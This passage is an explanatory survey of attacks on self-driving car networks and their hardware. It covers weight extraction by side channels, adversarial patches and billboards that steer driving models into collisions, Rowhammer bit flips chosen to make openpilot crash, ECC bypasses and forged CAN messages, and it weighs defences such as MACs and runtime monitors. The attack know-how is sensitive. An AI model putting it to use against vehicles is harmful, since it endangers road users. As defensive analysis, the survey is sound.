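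Driving computers may be more exposed than these simulations suggest. The simulated networks all used floating-point numbers, but car chips often run whole-number networks to save time and energy, and the researchers say these may be easier to attack. On the other hand, bigger accelerators do more calculations at once, which may make attacks harder. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) reports that an earlier attack on a highly parallel accelerator could recover only filters with a single input and output channel, which are rare in large networks.

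For now, the best way for a competitor to get an exact copy of a large driving network is to steal the key that decrypts its weights. Side-channel attacks may also work better against the cipher than against the network itself, since a key is only a few hundred bits long.

### Defences against measurement

A chip can hide its weights by masking, which splits each weight into random parts that add up to it. It might split a weight of 7 into 3 and 4 the first time, and into 9 and −2 the next. The chip multiplies each part by the input and adds the results, which gives the right answer, but neither part alone reveals anything about the 7.

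Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications. If that doubled the computing time, a network that takes 83 milliseconds per decision would take 166, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 2.3 metres during each decision instead of 1.15. That seems a bad trade for road safety, because every car with a masked network would react later on every trip to prevent a theft that nobody has yet managed on a network of this size.

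Shuffling the order of the multiplications adds less overhead, because the chip does the same amount of arithmetic. The attacker no longer knows when the chip uses each weight. But shuffling can still slow down a GPU, which reaches full speed only when it reads memory in a regular order. Horvath and colleagues warn that masking and shuffling may slow real-time systems too much.

They also suggest a defense with less overhead. A layer usually adds a fixed number, called a bias, at the end of each sum. If the GPU starts the running total from the bias instead of zero, an attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from 2¹⁶ to 2³². This works for the 16-bit networks they tested but not for the 8-bit ones, which store the bias in a different format.

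A metal shield would stop measurements from a distance, according to *Kraken*, but an owner with a screwdriver can remove it.

### How weights help someone cause a crash

For other road users, whether a stolen copy of a network helps someone cause a crash matters much more than which company profits from it. The main worry is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network err.

Suppose a tiny network looks at three pixels, a, b and c, and brakes if this score is above 1:

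score = 0.5a − 0.3b + 0.2c

If every pixel has a brightness of 3, the score is 1.2 and the car brakes. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.3. Someone who knows the weights darkens a and c and brightens b, which lowers the score by 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3, to 0.9, so the car does not brake. Someone who doesn't know the weights might brighten all three pixels, which raises the score to 1.32, and the car still brakes. A real camera frame has more than a million pixels, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect.

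Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four recent driving networks using recorded scenes from four cities. Each network scores a fixed list of possible paths and picks the best one, so an attacker only has to make a dangerous path score slightly higher than the best safe one. With full access to the weights, the researchers changed the pixels in the front camera's images by at most 3 percent of their brightness range. In one network, DiffusionDrive, this raised the share of scenes that ended in a collision from under 1 percent to 44 percent.

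To do this to a real car, an attacker would have to alter frames between the camera and the computer, and a message authentication code on each frame would reveal the change. The code wouldn't reveal a picture placed in the street, because the car's own camera photographs it. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a car and drove it in front of the victim's car. The screen showed patterns designed to nudge the victim's steering left or right. In a simulator, the victim's car followed the other car to the wrong destination on 34 of 39 routes, mostly while obeying the traffic rules. The researchers also steered a small model car indoors, using a phone as the screen.

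### How well attacks work without the weights

An attacker without the weights can build an attack on a different network and hope that it transfers to the target. Alternatively, they can query the target and improve the attack by trial and error. The published results disagree about how well this works:

| Test | With the target's weights | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bouzidi and colleagues, GTRS-Aug network | 24 collisions in 79 scenes | 12, using either of two related networks (9 with no attack) |
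| Bouzidi and colleagues, GTRS-Dense network | 16 collisions in 79 scenes | 6 or 8, using related networks (5 with no attack) |
| Sun and colleagues, TCP network | Victim followed 93 percent of the false route on average | 79 to 100 percent of each of four routes, using a related network |

Bouzidi and colleagues publish percentages rather than numbers of scenes, but all the percentages fit a sample of 79 scenes. With that sample size, the attack that transferred to GTRS-Aug caused only three more collisions than no attack, a difference that could easily be chance. Transfer between networks of different families was close to zero. Bouzidi and colleagues count any drop in the driving score as a success, so they report a 100 percent success rate even for some of these weak transfers.

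*UniAda* (2026) also found that its own attack and two rival attacks transferred poorly between two driving networks. These results suggest that keeping weights secret helps a good deal.

The experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests the opposite. They designed their patterns on one version of a network and tested them on two others with different layer sizes and weights, one of which had been trained further on new data. The patterns still controlled the victim for most or all of every route. However, the experiment covered only four routes, and all three versions use the same type of image-processing network, so the attacker's version closely resembled the target.

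In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) did not need even a close relative of the target network to attack it. They tested three networks that combine vision with a language model, as Alpamayo does. Using only queries, they designed posters for a simulated bus shelter and billboard that made the networks recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian or steering into a barrier. The posters were 73 to 91 percent as effective on other networks as on the one they were designed for.

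Transfer was strongest between the two networks whose image encoders derive from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released to the public in 2021. Many developers start from public components like this because training their own would be expensive. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this habit. The attack uses the internals of a network's Transformer backbone, the large general-purpose part, but not those of the part that plans the route. If a carmaker takes its backbone from the internet and encrypts only what it has added, an attacker can already get the internals this attack requires.

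*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) also reports that attacks transfer well between vision-language models, though a model trained for driving resisted them better than general-purpose models did.

The differences between these studies probably come more from the attacks than from the networks. Faint noise on every pixel has to match the fine detail of the target's calculations, and even a change of image resolution can make it fail. A large, bright pattern on a billboard can mislead any network that has learned to respond to similar shapes. The billboard is the greater danger to road users because it doesn't require access to the camera cable, and keeping the network secret seems to offer the least protection against it.

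### The argument from secrecy to safety

The case for encrypting weights as a safety measure goes as follows:

1. An attacker with the weights can build stronger adversarial examples.
2. An attacker without them cannot do nearly as well.
3. Encryption keeps the weights secret.

Therefore encrypting the weights makes road users safer.

The advantage in the first step is real, at least in simulators and on recorded scenes. How much of it secrecy takes away depends on the other two steps. Let w be the number of extra crashes per thousand attacks when attackers have the weights, n the number when they don't, and q the chance that the weights stay secret. Encryption then prevents this share of the extra crashes:

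q × (1 − n/w)

For GTRS-Aug, attackers with the weights caused 15 extra collisions (w) and attackers with only a related network caused 3 (n), so n/w is 0.2. Encryption would prevent 80 percent of the extra collisions if it were certain to keep the weights secret, and 40 percent if there were an even chance that they would be stolen anyway. For the networks that Sun and colleagues misled without having the weights, n is close to w, so encryption prevents almost nothing.

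A carmaker should not assume that q is close to 1, because the weights stay secret only if nobody extracts them from any car in the fleet. A small research team with a board from a scrapyard could obtain Tesla's weight key.

An attacker can also do well with an inexact copy. Qaiss and colleagues used their approximate copies of the small image classifier to design adversarial examples. These fooled the original as often as examples made with its true weights, and more often than examples from an ordinary imitation trained on the same kind of images. Even a copy of only the first few layers helped, because the researchers could train the missing layers themselves. The test used small photographs rather than driving, and the copies came from noise-free simulations. Still, a defence can fail long before the attacker has every weight.

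### Networks that anyone can download

Some driving networks have no secret weights to protect. NVIDIA publishes Alpamayo's weights, and the company comma.ai publishes openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners install themselves. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes openpilot as a production system that fits more than 80 car models. The study misled openpilot's lane-centring with specially designed, dirty-looking patches of road, and targeted openpilot partly because it was the only open-source production system of its kind.

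An open network makes an attacker's work easier, but it also lets outsiders look for weaknesses and test remedies. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), for example, measured how well safety interventions limit the danger from such patches. With an encrypted network, outsiders would first have to break into the car or ask the maker for permission.

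Open networks pose a problem for the argument that secrecy keeps road users safe. If they were safe only while the weights stayed secret, nobody should put Alpamayo, whose weights are public, in a car. A defender of secrecy could accept that conclusion, or reply that carmakers can encrypt the smaller student models they train from Alpamayo. But the students learn to drive like their teacher, so an attacker can download the teacher and practise attacks on it. Sun and colleagues' patterns still worked both after a change of layer sizes and after further training. How well attacks transfer from Alpamayo to its students remains to be tested, because none of these experiments included them.

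Makers of open networks need defences that work even when the attacker knows everything about the network. Bouzidi and colleagues found that blurring the images or adding random noise barely helped three of their four networks. They recommend a separate check between the network and the brakes, which uses ordinary geometry to reject any path that hits an obstacle or exceeds the limits of the car's motion. The check needs reliable obstacle positions, preferably from a sensor that the attacker has not also fooled. It would also protect an encrypted network, even after a theft.

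Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since the nineteenth century: a system should remain secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. They can replace a stolen key in seconds, but a carmaker whose weights leak would have to train a substantially different network and repeat the testing while the old network stays on the road.

### The harm to the maker

A carmaker can reply that theft is harmful even if it never causes a crash. A rival that copies a network without paying to train it can undercut the company that did pay. If theft were common, companies might spend less on developing and testing better networks, which could make driving more dangerous. This effect is plausible but hard to measure. NVIDIA's decision to publish Alpamayo suggests that at least one large company sees more profit in giving weights away, but NVIDIA sells the chips that run them,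 and a carmaker that doesn't sell chips has more to lose.

These are good reasons to encrypt weights, especially since decrypting them once at start-up adds little delay, but weaker reasons to accept masking or anything else that slows every decision the car makes.

Theft could also endanger people in the thief's own cars. A rival might install the stolen network in a car whose cameras, brakes and steering differ from those it was trained and tested with. The original maker's signature would not prevent this, because the rival's computer checks for the rival's signature.

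## Altering a network's weights in memory

An attacker with a copy of a driving network can use it to find pictures that fool the network and to work out which weights to change. Researchers have ruined an image-recognition network by using only software to change a single bit in a GPU's memory from 0 to 1. Such an attack leaves the signed file in flash storage intact, so the car would still pass secure boot and attestation.

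### What one bit can do

Many networks store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with a sign bit s, five exponent bits e and ten fraction bits m. The value of the weight is:

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

For a weight of 0.25, the stored exponent e is 13, or 01101 in binary. Flipping its top bit changes e to 29, or 11101, and the weight to 2¹⁴ = 16,384. The same flip multiplies nearly any weight between −1 and 1 by 65,536.

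Other networks store each weight as an 8-bit whole number from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a fixed step to get the weight's value. With a step of 0.01, the weight 0.25 is stored as 25, or 00011001. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it gives 10011001, or −103, and the weight becomes −1.03. With this step, no flip can move a weight outside the range from −1.28 to 1.27.

| How the weight 0.25 is stored | Flipped bit | New value |
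|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating-point | Top exponent bit | 16,384 |
| 16-bit floating-point | Sign bit | −0.25 |
| 16-bit floating-point | Lowest fraction bit | 0.2502 |
| 8-bit whole number | Top bit | −1.03 |
| 8-bit whole number | Lowest bit | 0.24 |

A weight of 16,384 dominates its layer's sum, and the resulting error carries into every later layer. The network may tolerate a weight of −1.03, which shifts the sum by about as much as a few ordinary weights do.

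An attacker therefore needs more flips to ruin an 8-bit network, but not many more. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, cite an attack on an 8-bit ResNet-18, an image classifier, that flipped 13 of the network's 93 million bits. Those flips cut the network's accuracy from 69.8 percent to 0.1 percent, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. They also say fewer than ten flips can ruin a language model with a billion weights.

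To find those 13 bits, an attacker has to calculate how strongly each weight affects the output, which requires knowing the weights. Keeping the weights secret therefore also helps protect them from tampering.

### Rowhammer

DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks, so the computer refreshes every row of memory many times a second. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. If a program reads the same row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip, even though the program has no permission to access that row. Researchers first described this effect, called Rowhammer, in 2014.

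Memory makers responded with circuits that detect frequently read rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers evade them by also reading decoy rows.

A Rowhammer attacker only has to run an ordinary program on the computer, whereas the interposer attacks on servers require someone to open the case. In a car, a remote intruder would have to get a program onto the driving computer, but would not need to control its operating system.

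In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. They could flip only eight bits in the four sections of memory they tested, and they used four of those bits to attack five image-recognition networks with 16-bit weights. The attacking program shared the GPU with the network, and the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off.

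Two of the four flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight. One of these reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent, and the other four networks did just as badly. The other two flips hit fraction bits and changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers could not choose which bits of memory were weak, so they moved the network around in memory until a weak bit held part of an important weight. On average, it took eight tries to reduce a network's accuracy by more than 99 percent.

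### From flipped bits to control of the computer

In April 2026, three groups published attacks on page tables, the records of which parts of memory each program may use. A single bit flip in a page table can let the attacker's program edit another page table, and so read and write all of the GPU's memory.

*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, went on to take over the main processor's memory as well, in about 63 seconds on average after finding a suitable weak bit. It flipped bits in 16 of the 17 RTX A6000 cards tested. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, corrupted the page directory, a table that points to the page tables. It flipped 1,171 bits on a cheaper card, the RTX 3060, and 202 on an A6000, according to Tom's Hardware.

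Both takeovers work only if the IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is a circuit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. Schneier says in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that it is off by default. In *GPUBreach*, the third group, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), succeeded with the IOMMU on by combining their bit flips with bugs in NVIDIA's driver. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this attack gives the attacker full control of the computer.

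A page-table attack would be worse for a car than an attack that only ruins the network. An intruder with access to all of the memory can replace any weights, not only those stored in weak bits. They can also copy the network, even if the memory is encrypted.

### Getting past the error-correcting code

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised owners to switch on ECC. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., CCS 2026) showed that ECC alone does not prevent such attacks.

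A toy code shows where ECC reaches its limit. Suppose a computer stores each bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If it later reads a mixture, it chooses whichever valid pattern is closer:

| Flips in 0000 | The computer reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Repairs it to 0000 |
| Two | 0011 | Reports an error, because both patterns are equally close |
| Three | 0111 | "Repairs" it to 1111, which is wrong |

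Real ECC needs much less extra data. On the A6000, one check byte seems to cover 16 bytes of data, but the limits are the same. Earlier GPU attacks produced so few flips that two hardly ever fell within the same 16 bytes. GPUThor hammers much harder and flips 72,000 to 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four card models.

With ECC on, the researchers produced 94 double flips and one triple flip in four sections of an A6000's memory. ECC treated the three flipped bits as a single-bit error and changed a fourth bit, and the GPU kept running. This triple flip allowed the researchers to take over the whole computer.

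The ECC detected the double flips, but the GPU kept working with the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before it stopped. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 centimetres in that time, so the bad data alone would do little harm. But the researchers needed less than one millisecond to take over a computer whose IOMMU was off. Finding suitable bits in advance took four days.

Attackers can also use the detected errors to shut the GPU down. The A6000 needs a complete reset after each error, and the researchers could cause about one error an hour. In a moving car, the driving network would stop until the reset finished. Some newer GPUs can instead stop just the program that hit the error.

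The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the attack takes over computers with any of the four GPU models while ECC is on. The paper supports this only for the A6000. The researchers rented the other three in the cloud, and the provider did not let them switch ECC on.

| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Result | Works with ECC on? |
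|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined image-recognition networks | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the computer, if the IOMMU is off | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the computer | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the computer, if the IOMMU is off | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the computer | Yes |

### Which memory is vulnerable

All five attacks targeted GDDR6, a type of memory for graphics cards. Cars mostly use LPDDR, which was designed for phones and needs less power. Thor has LPDDR5X, and none of these studies tested that type or any automotive board.

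| Memory | Computers tested | Did bits flip? |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards | Yes, on nearly all |
| Graphics memory on other cards | A laptop RTX 3080, an A10 and newer Ada cards | No |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | Data-centre GPUs | No |
| DDR5 | A desktop computer | Yes |
| LPDDR4 | A Raspberry Pi 4 | Yes, in preliminary work |
| LPDDR5X | None in these studies | Unknown |

Older LPDDR gives carmakers little reason for confidence. According to Hu and colleagues, the fewest reads known to flip a bit fell from about 139,000 in DDR3 to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4. *Enabling Efficient and Scalable DRAM Read Disturbance Mitigation via New Experimental Insights* (2024) describes tests of 1,580 DDR3, DDR4 and LPDDR4 chips in which the problem also got worse with each generation.

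In a driving computer, as in a phone, the GPU and the main processor share DRAM. In 2018, researchers used a phone's built-in GPU to flip bits in LPDDR3. Plin, Fauberteau and Nguyen (2025), in *OpenGL GPU-Based Rowhammer Attack (Work in Progress)*, report the same for LPDDR4 on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer. They counted about 1,024 flips in each run of more than 20 hours. The flips came in regular blocks of 32 rows, which is odd because Rowhammer usually affects scattered weak cells, so the experiment should be repeated.

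The negative results for other memory types may not last either. GPUHammer's method gave 16 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, and about a year later GPUThor's gave over 7,000 times as many on the same GPU model. DDR5 also seemed safer until researchers at ETH Zürich, with Google's support, broke its defences. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) quotes them as saying they had proved that ECC inside the memory chips "does not stop RowHammer".

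A better defence counts how often each row is read and raises an alarm when a count gets too high. The industry plans to include it in future DDR5 and in LPDDR6, according to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*. It will not help cars sold today with LPDDR5X, because that memory is soldered to the board and can't easily be replaced.

### Two flips in a driver-assistance network

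Someone who wants to cause a particular crash gains little from making an image classifier fail completely. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, looked for bit flips that make a car speed up or steer the wrong way. They studied the network in openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance system. The network's weights are public, and in the main experiment they were 32-bit floating-point numbers.

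The researchers flipped two bits per attack. Over 53 billion pairs are possible, so they narrowed the search in two steps. First they scored every weight w on recorded drives:

importance = (g × w)²

Here g measures how much the error in the predicted path changes when the weight changes slightly. A weight of 0.2 with a g of 5 scores 1, while a weight of 2 with a g of 0.1 scores 0.04. The researchers kept the 100 weights with the highest scores.

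Next they flipped the candidate bits in those weights one at a time and measured how far each flip moved the predicted path in the direction they wanted, such as left. They kept the bit with the largest effect, then searched for a second bit to flip along with it. Nearly all the bits they chose were exponent or sign bits.

They also timed the attack. To cause a rear-end crash, their software waited until the car was less than about 2.5 seconds behind the one in front and closing in. To push the car out of its lane, the software waited until the car was moving fast enough and was close to the lane line.

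The simulator fed the network's decisions back into the car's motion, so each error affected the network's next input. The car started at 35 miles an hour, 50 metres behind another car. In the four scenarios, the road curved, the car in front slowed down, the car in front stopped, or another car cut in. The researchers tried five kinds of attack (speeding up, steering left, steering right, and speeding up while steering either way) 20 times in each scenario, or 400 runs in all.

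| Bits flipped | Moment | Ran into the car in front | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 0% |
| Sign bits of two random weights | Chosen | 0% | 0% |
| Sign bits of two of the 20 most important weights | Chosen | 1.5% | 0% |
| The pair found by the search | Random | 21.5% | 59% |
| The pair found by the search | Chosen | 24.5% | 61% |

When the attacker chose both which bits to flip and when to flip them, 85.5 percent of the runs ended in a crash, on average 5.1 seconds after the flips. Choosing the moment added only five percentage points, far less than choosing the bits. Steering attacks worked best, and those that pushed the car to the right made it leave its lane in every run and crash in 87.5 percent of them.

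Many runs became dangerous before they ended in a crash. The car followed too closely in 42 percent of all runs and left its lane in 76 percent. Zhao and colleagues say their method caused 29.56 times as many of these hazards as the best alternative. They seem to have added the two percentages and divided the sum, 118.25, by the alternative's total of 4. But the alternatives flipped only sign bits, while their method could also flip exponent bits, which does much more damage, so part of its advantage comes from the kind of bit it flipped. The study does not show how often flipping a random exponent bit would cause a crash.

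The attack also worked on a newer version of openpilot with 16-bit weights and a redesigned network. In two scenarios, bit flips meant to make the car speed up made it hit the car ahead in 27.5 percent of runs.

These crash rates probably overstate the danger on the road. Openpilot requires a driver to supervise it, and an alert driver might brake or take the wheel within five seconds. The researchers also wrote the flips directly into the network, so they didn't show that Rowhammer could produce them. A real attacker would need weak memory cells at both chosen bits, and the car would have to be in the right situation when they flipped.

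Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because standard ECC cannot repair them. ECC can still detect them, and would do so within a fraction of a second because a driving network rereads its weights for every decision. The simulated cars kept driving with the corrupted weights, so the results apply to a car that lacks ECC or does not act on its warnings. Whether a warning prevents a crash depends on how the car responds.

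### What each defence detects

A message authentication code (MAC) on each block of memory would close the gap that GPUThor exploits, because it detects three flips as reliably as one. With a 64-bit tag, a random change has about a one in 18 billion billion chance of passing the check. A MAC cannot repair the data, though, so the car would have to reload the weights from storage. A design could use ECC to repair the common single errors and a MAC to catch whatever the ECC misses or repairs wrongly.

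A MAC also protects page tables, because the chip rejects a corrupted entry before using it. But a MAC doesn't stop an intruder who already controls the operating system. When the intruder's program writes new weights, the chip computes a valid tag for them, as it would for any other program.

Runtime monitors check the network's behavior rather than the contents of its memory. BARE-AI, which Rahaman and colleagues published in October 2026, adds counters to the neural accelerator that measure properties of each layer's output, such as how many values are zero and how widely the values are spread. A small built-in classifier compares these measurements with those of the undamaged network. If they are abnormal, the system identifies the affected layer and moves its most unusual weights back towards normal values.

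In tests, the system detected attacks with up to 98 percent accuracy on image networks and 74 to 95 percent on language models. The repair brought image networks almost back to normal but only partly restored language models. A car would do better to reload the signed weights from storage, since the repair only estimates their original values. The monitor adds about 10 percent to the computing time. For a network that takes 83 milliseconds per decision, this adds about 8 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 12 centimetres.

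Rahaman and colleagues argue that ECC needs more check bits for every additional flip it has to handle, while their monitor's overhead stays the same. A MAC's overhead also stays the same, and it detects changes to the data much more reliably. The monitor is more useful for problems that a MAC cannot detect, such as an error inside the GPU or new weights written by an intruder.

| Change | ECC | MAC | Runtime monitor |
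|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit | Repairs it | Detects it | May detect it |
| Two flipped bits in a block | Detects them | Detects them | May detect them |
| Three or more | May miss them or "repair" the wrong bit | Detects them | May detect them |
| Weights and check bits forged with a probe | Misses it | Detects it | May detect it |
| New weights written by an intruder's program | Misses it | Misses it | May detect it |
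| An error inside the GPU | Misses it | Misses it | May detect it |

False alarms would be a serious problem for a monitor. A network that takes 83 milliseconds per decision makes about 12 decisions a second. If the monitor wrongly flagged one decision in a hundred, the car would have a false alarm about every eight seconds.

Software can also periodically rehash the weights in DRAM and compare the result with the signed hash. Checking the 16 GB of weights in the language part of Alpamayo 1.5 every second would use about 6 percent of Thor's memory bandwidth. Checking them every minute would use 0.1 percent, but crashes in Zhao and colleagues' simulation came after about five seconds on average.

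### One flipped bit in encrypted memory

If the DRAM is encrypted, Rowhammer flips a bit of the ciphertext. What happens to the weights then depends on the encryption method.

In counter mode, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. Suppose a weight is 25, or 00011001, and the pad that hides it is 10110100. The ciphertext is 10101101. If Rowhammer flips the top bit, the chip reads 00101101, removes the pad and gets 10011001, or −103. The same flip would produce −103 without encryption, so an attacker who knows which bit of the weight to flip can still flip it.

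With AES-XTS, the method Jetson Thor uses, one flipped bit randomizes the whole 16-byte block, which holds sixteen 8-bit weights. With a step of 0.01, each weight becomes a random number between −1.28 and 1.27. The attacker can't choose the new values, so the pairs selected in Zhao and colleagues' study would not have their intended effect. The car might swerve to either side, brake, or carry on almost normally.

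For 16-bit floating-point weights, AES-XTS can make a random flip more harmful. A block holds eight such weights, and after decryption each has an even chance of a 1 in its top exponent bit. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1/2)⁸ = 99.6 percent

Without encryption, a bit flip in a 16-bit weight has only a one-in-16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit. Two of the four flips in the GPUHammer experiment were harmless because they hit fraction bits. With AES-XTS, each of those two flips would almost certainly have produced at least one weight far outside the normal range.

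If the chip computes the ECC from the encrypted data, it can repair a single flip before decryption, and the block decrypts correctly. Flips that ECC does not repair still scramble the block. A MAC would let the chip detect them before the GPU used the weights, with either encryption method. Google concludes that memory encryption without cryptographic integrity "offers no valuable defense against Rowhammer". Encryption alone, at least with AES-XTS, keeps the attacker from making precise changes but does not prevent the damage.

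### Crashes on real roads

None of these studies documents a road crash caused by altered weights. Zhao and colleagues say that bit flips have contributed to real-world incidents, but they cite two laboratory studies and a 2013 article about a lawsuit against Toyota. In that case, an expert witness argued that a flipped bit could have disabled part of the software controlling a car's throttle. The software did not contain a neural network.

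A crash caused by a flipped bit in the network's weights would be hard to identify. The flipped bit disappears when the computer restarts and loads the correct weights from storage, and an event data recorder saves the car's speed and braking but not its weights. Investigators would see that the car had misjudged the road, but an undamaged network sometimes makes the same mistake. The computer's log of memory errors might help them, but it would record a triple flip like the one in the GPUThor experiment as a successful repair.

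## Authenticating sensor data, and the deceptions it cannot detect

A driving network with undamaged weights still makes mistakes if someone feeds it false images. An attacker could swap frames on the camera cable, fit a different camera, or send the brakes a command that the driving computer never issued. A message authentication code (MAC) can detect all three if the attacker does not have the key, but it cannot detect an attacker deceiving a genuine camera by changing the scene in front of it.

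### Pairing a camera with its computer

Before a camera and a driving computer can use a MAC, they have to agree on a secret key. The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind the CSI-2 standard that car cameras commonly use to send images, describes a method in its *MIPI Camera Security Framework*. The components authenticate themselves and set up a secure session with a protocol called SPDM. In a typical exchange, the camera presents a certificate containing its public key, the computer sends a random number, and the camera signs it with a private key that stays in its chip. The two then agree on a session key, much as Tesla's cars do with Tesla's servers. Because the key changes between sessions, a frame recorded on an earlier drive fails the check.

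DriveOS 7.0 authenticates the camera as well as its messages, according to NVIDIA's feature list. Each participant has a unique identifier that cannot change, each session has its own identifier, and only a defined set of participants can join. The last rule could keep out a genuine camera from a scrapyard, even if its certificate is valid. It could also stop an independent workshop from fitting a used camera after a collision, unless the carmaker lets the workshop pair it.

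The exchange delays the first secure image after the car starts. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* describes an optional mode, planned for 2026, that halves the number of steps.

The camera's chip computes the message authentication code (MAC) tag, and the system-on-chip (SoC) checks it. The deserializer and other chips between them need no key, so an attacker who replaces one can interrupt the video but can't alter it undetected. The protection ends inside the SoC, where the image processor changes nearly every pixel when it corrects the colours, so the camera's tag no longer matches. The SoC then stores the frame in DRAM, which Jetson Thor encrypts but does not check for changes.

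A carmaker can use one tag per frame or tag smaller pieces separately. A single tag adds the least data, and it causes little delay if the network has to wait for the complete frame anyway. MIPI's method also lets the carmaker protect only part of a frame, or none of it. This saves power, but an attacker who finds the unprotected part can erase a pedestrian there.

Cameras also receive commands, for example to change the exposure. An attacker who can send a false command to overexpose the picture doesn't need to forge a frame, because the camera will compute a valid tag for the all-white image. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* dates the current specification for image data to April 2024. MIPI released its protection for commands in December 2025.

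### Why makers leave video unencrypted

MIPI defines one set of algorithms for cameras with limited hardware and another for those with dedicated security circuits. Each set computes a different kind of message authentication code (MAC), but only the second can also encrypt the video. Makers that do not plan to support encryption can leave out the cipher, according to *Enhancing Automotive Security and Safety through CSEv2.0 Test Vector Validation*.

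MIPI gives power, heat and complexity as reasons for this choice. A car camera is a small sealed box, often in direct sun, and a warm image sensor produces noisier pictures. Anyone nearby can see the street the camera is filming, so reading a frame gives an attacker little help in causing a crash, while changing it could help much more.

Encryption still has some value. MIPI lists images that reveal a car's location as a privacy risk, and someone who taps an unencrypted cable could record where the owner goes. The same recording would help an attacker who measures the GPU's emissions to extract the neural network's weights, since that attack requires knowing the network's inputs.

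### Short tags between control units

Many commands to the motor, brakes and steering travel over CAN, a network from the 1980s. A classic CAN message carries at most 8 bytes of data and no proof of who sent it. *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (Wiemer and Wagner, 2026) mentions thefts in which criminals attached a device to a car's wiring and impersonated a trusted control unit.

Carmakers can protect these messages with Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC), a standard from AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers. A full AES-based MAC takes up 16 bytes, twice the capacity of a CAN message. The sender therefore computes the full MAC but transmits only the beginning of it:

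t = first 24 bits of MAC(K, identifier ‖ message ‖ counter)

The sender also sends only the last few bits of the counter, and the receiver works out the rest. Suppose the last accepted message had counter 1,000, and the last 8 bits of the next message's counter equal 5. Those bits repeat every 256 messages, so the receiver computes the MAC with 1,029, the first matching number after 1,000. If an attacker replays message 773, whose counter has the same last 8 bits, the receiver again uses 1,029 and the tags don't match.

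AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) defines three profiles. The times in the table assume 100 guesses a second and no lockout after failures:

| | Counter bits sent | Tag bits sent | Average time until a guess succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | 8 | 24 | 47 hours |
| Profile 2 | None | 24 | 23 hours |
| Profile 3, for CAN | 4 | 28 | 31 days |
| A 64-bit tag, for comparison | | 64 | 6 billion years |

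A 24-bit tag has about 16.8 million (2²⁴) possible values. In Profiles 1 and 3, genuine messages keep advancing the counter and changing the correct tag, so the attacker can't rule out values already tried. The specification cites NIST's view that 64 bits or more give enough protection against guessing, but a 64-bit tag would fill the whole CAN message.

Profile 2 uses no counter, so the correct tag for a given message stays the same. An attacker trying to forge that message can rule out each tag that fails, which halves the average time needed, and can replay a recorded message without guessing a tag. AUTOSAR allows this profile only where the control units have no synchronized counter.

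A receiver that has missed some messages may reconstruct the wrong counter, so SecOC lets it retry the check with the next possible value. Each retry also gives a forged tag another chance to match. With two retries per message, the average time to a successful forgery under Profile 1 falls from 47 hours to less than 16.

The effect of a lucky guess depends on the command. If a motor controller receives a new command every 10 milliseconds, a genuine one soon replaces the forgery, but a single forged message may be enough to unlock a door. An intruder who could guess on 1,000 cars at once would succeed on one about every three minutes.

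Locking out a sender after failed checks would stop an attacker from guessing tags, but the attacker could then silence a genuine control unit by sending bad tags in its name. SecOC also has an optional override that accepts messages even when they fail the check. So even if a carmaker says its cars use SecOC, they may still accept some forged messages.

### A replay test on a physical bus

CAN FD, a newer version of CAN, carries up to 64 bytes per message, enough for a full authentication tag. In *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness*, Krishnamoorthy and Nandha (2026) built a circuit that encrypts each message and adds a 16-byte tag and 2 bytes of a counter.

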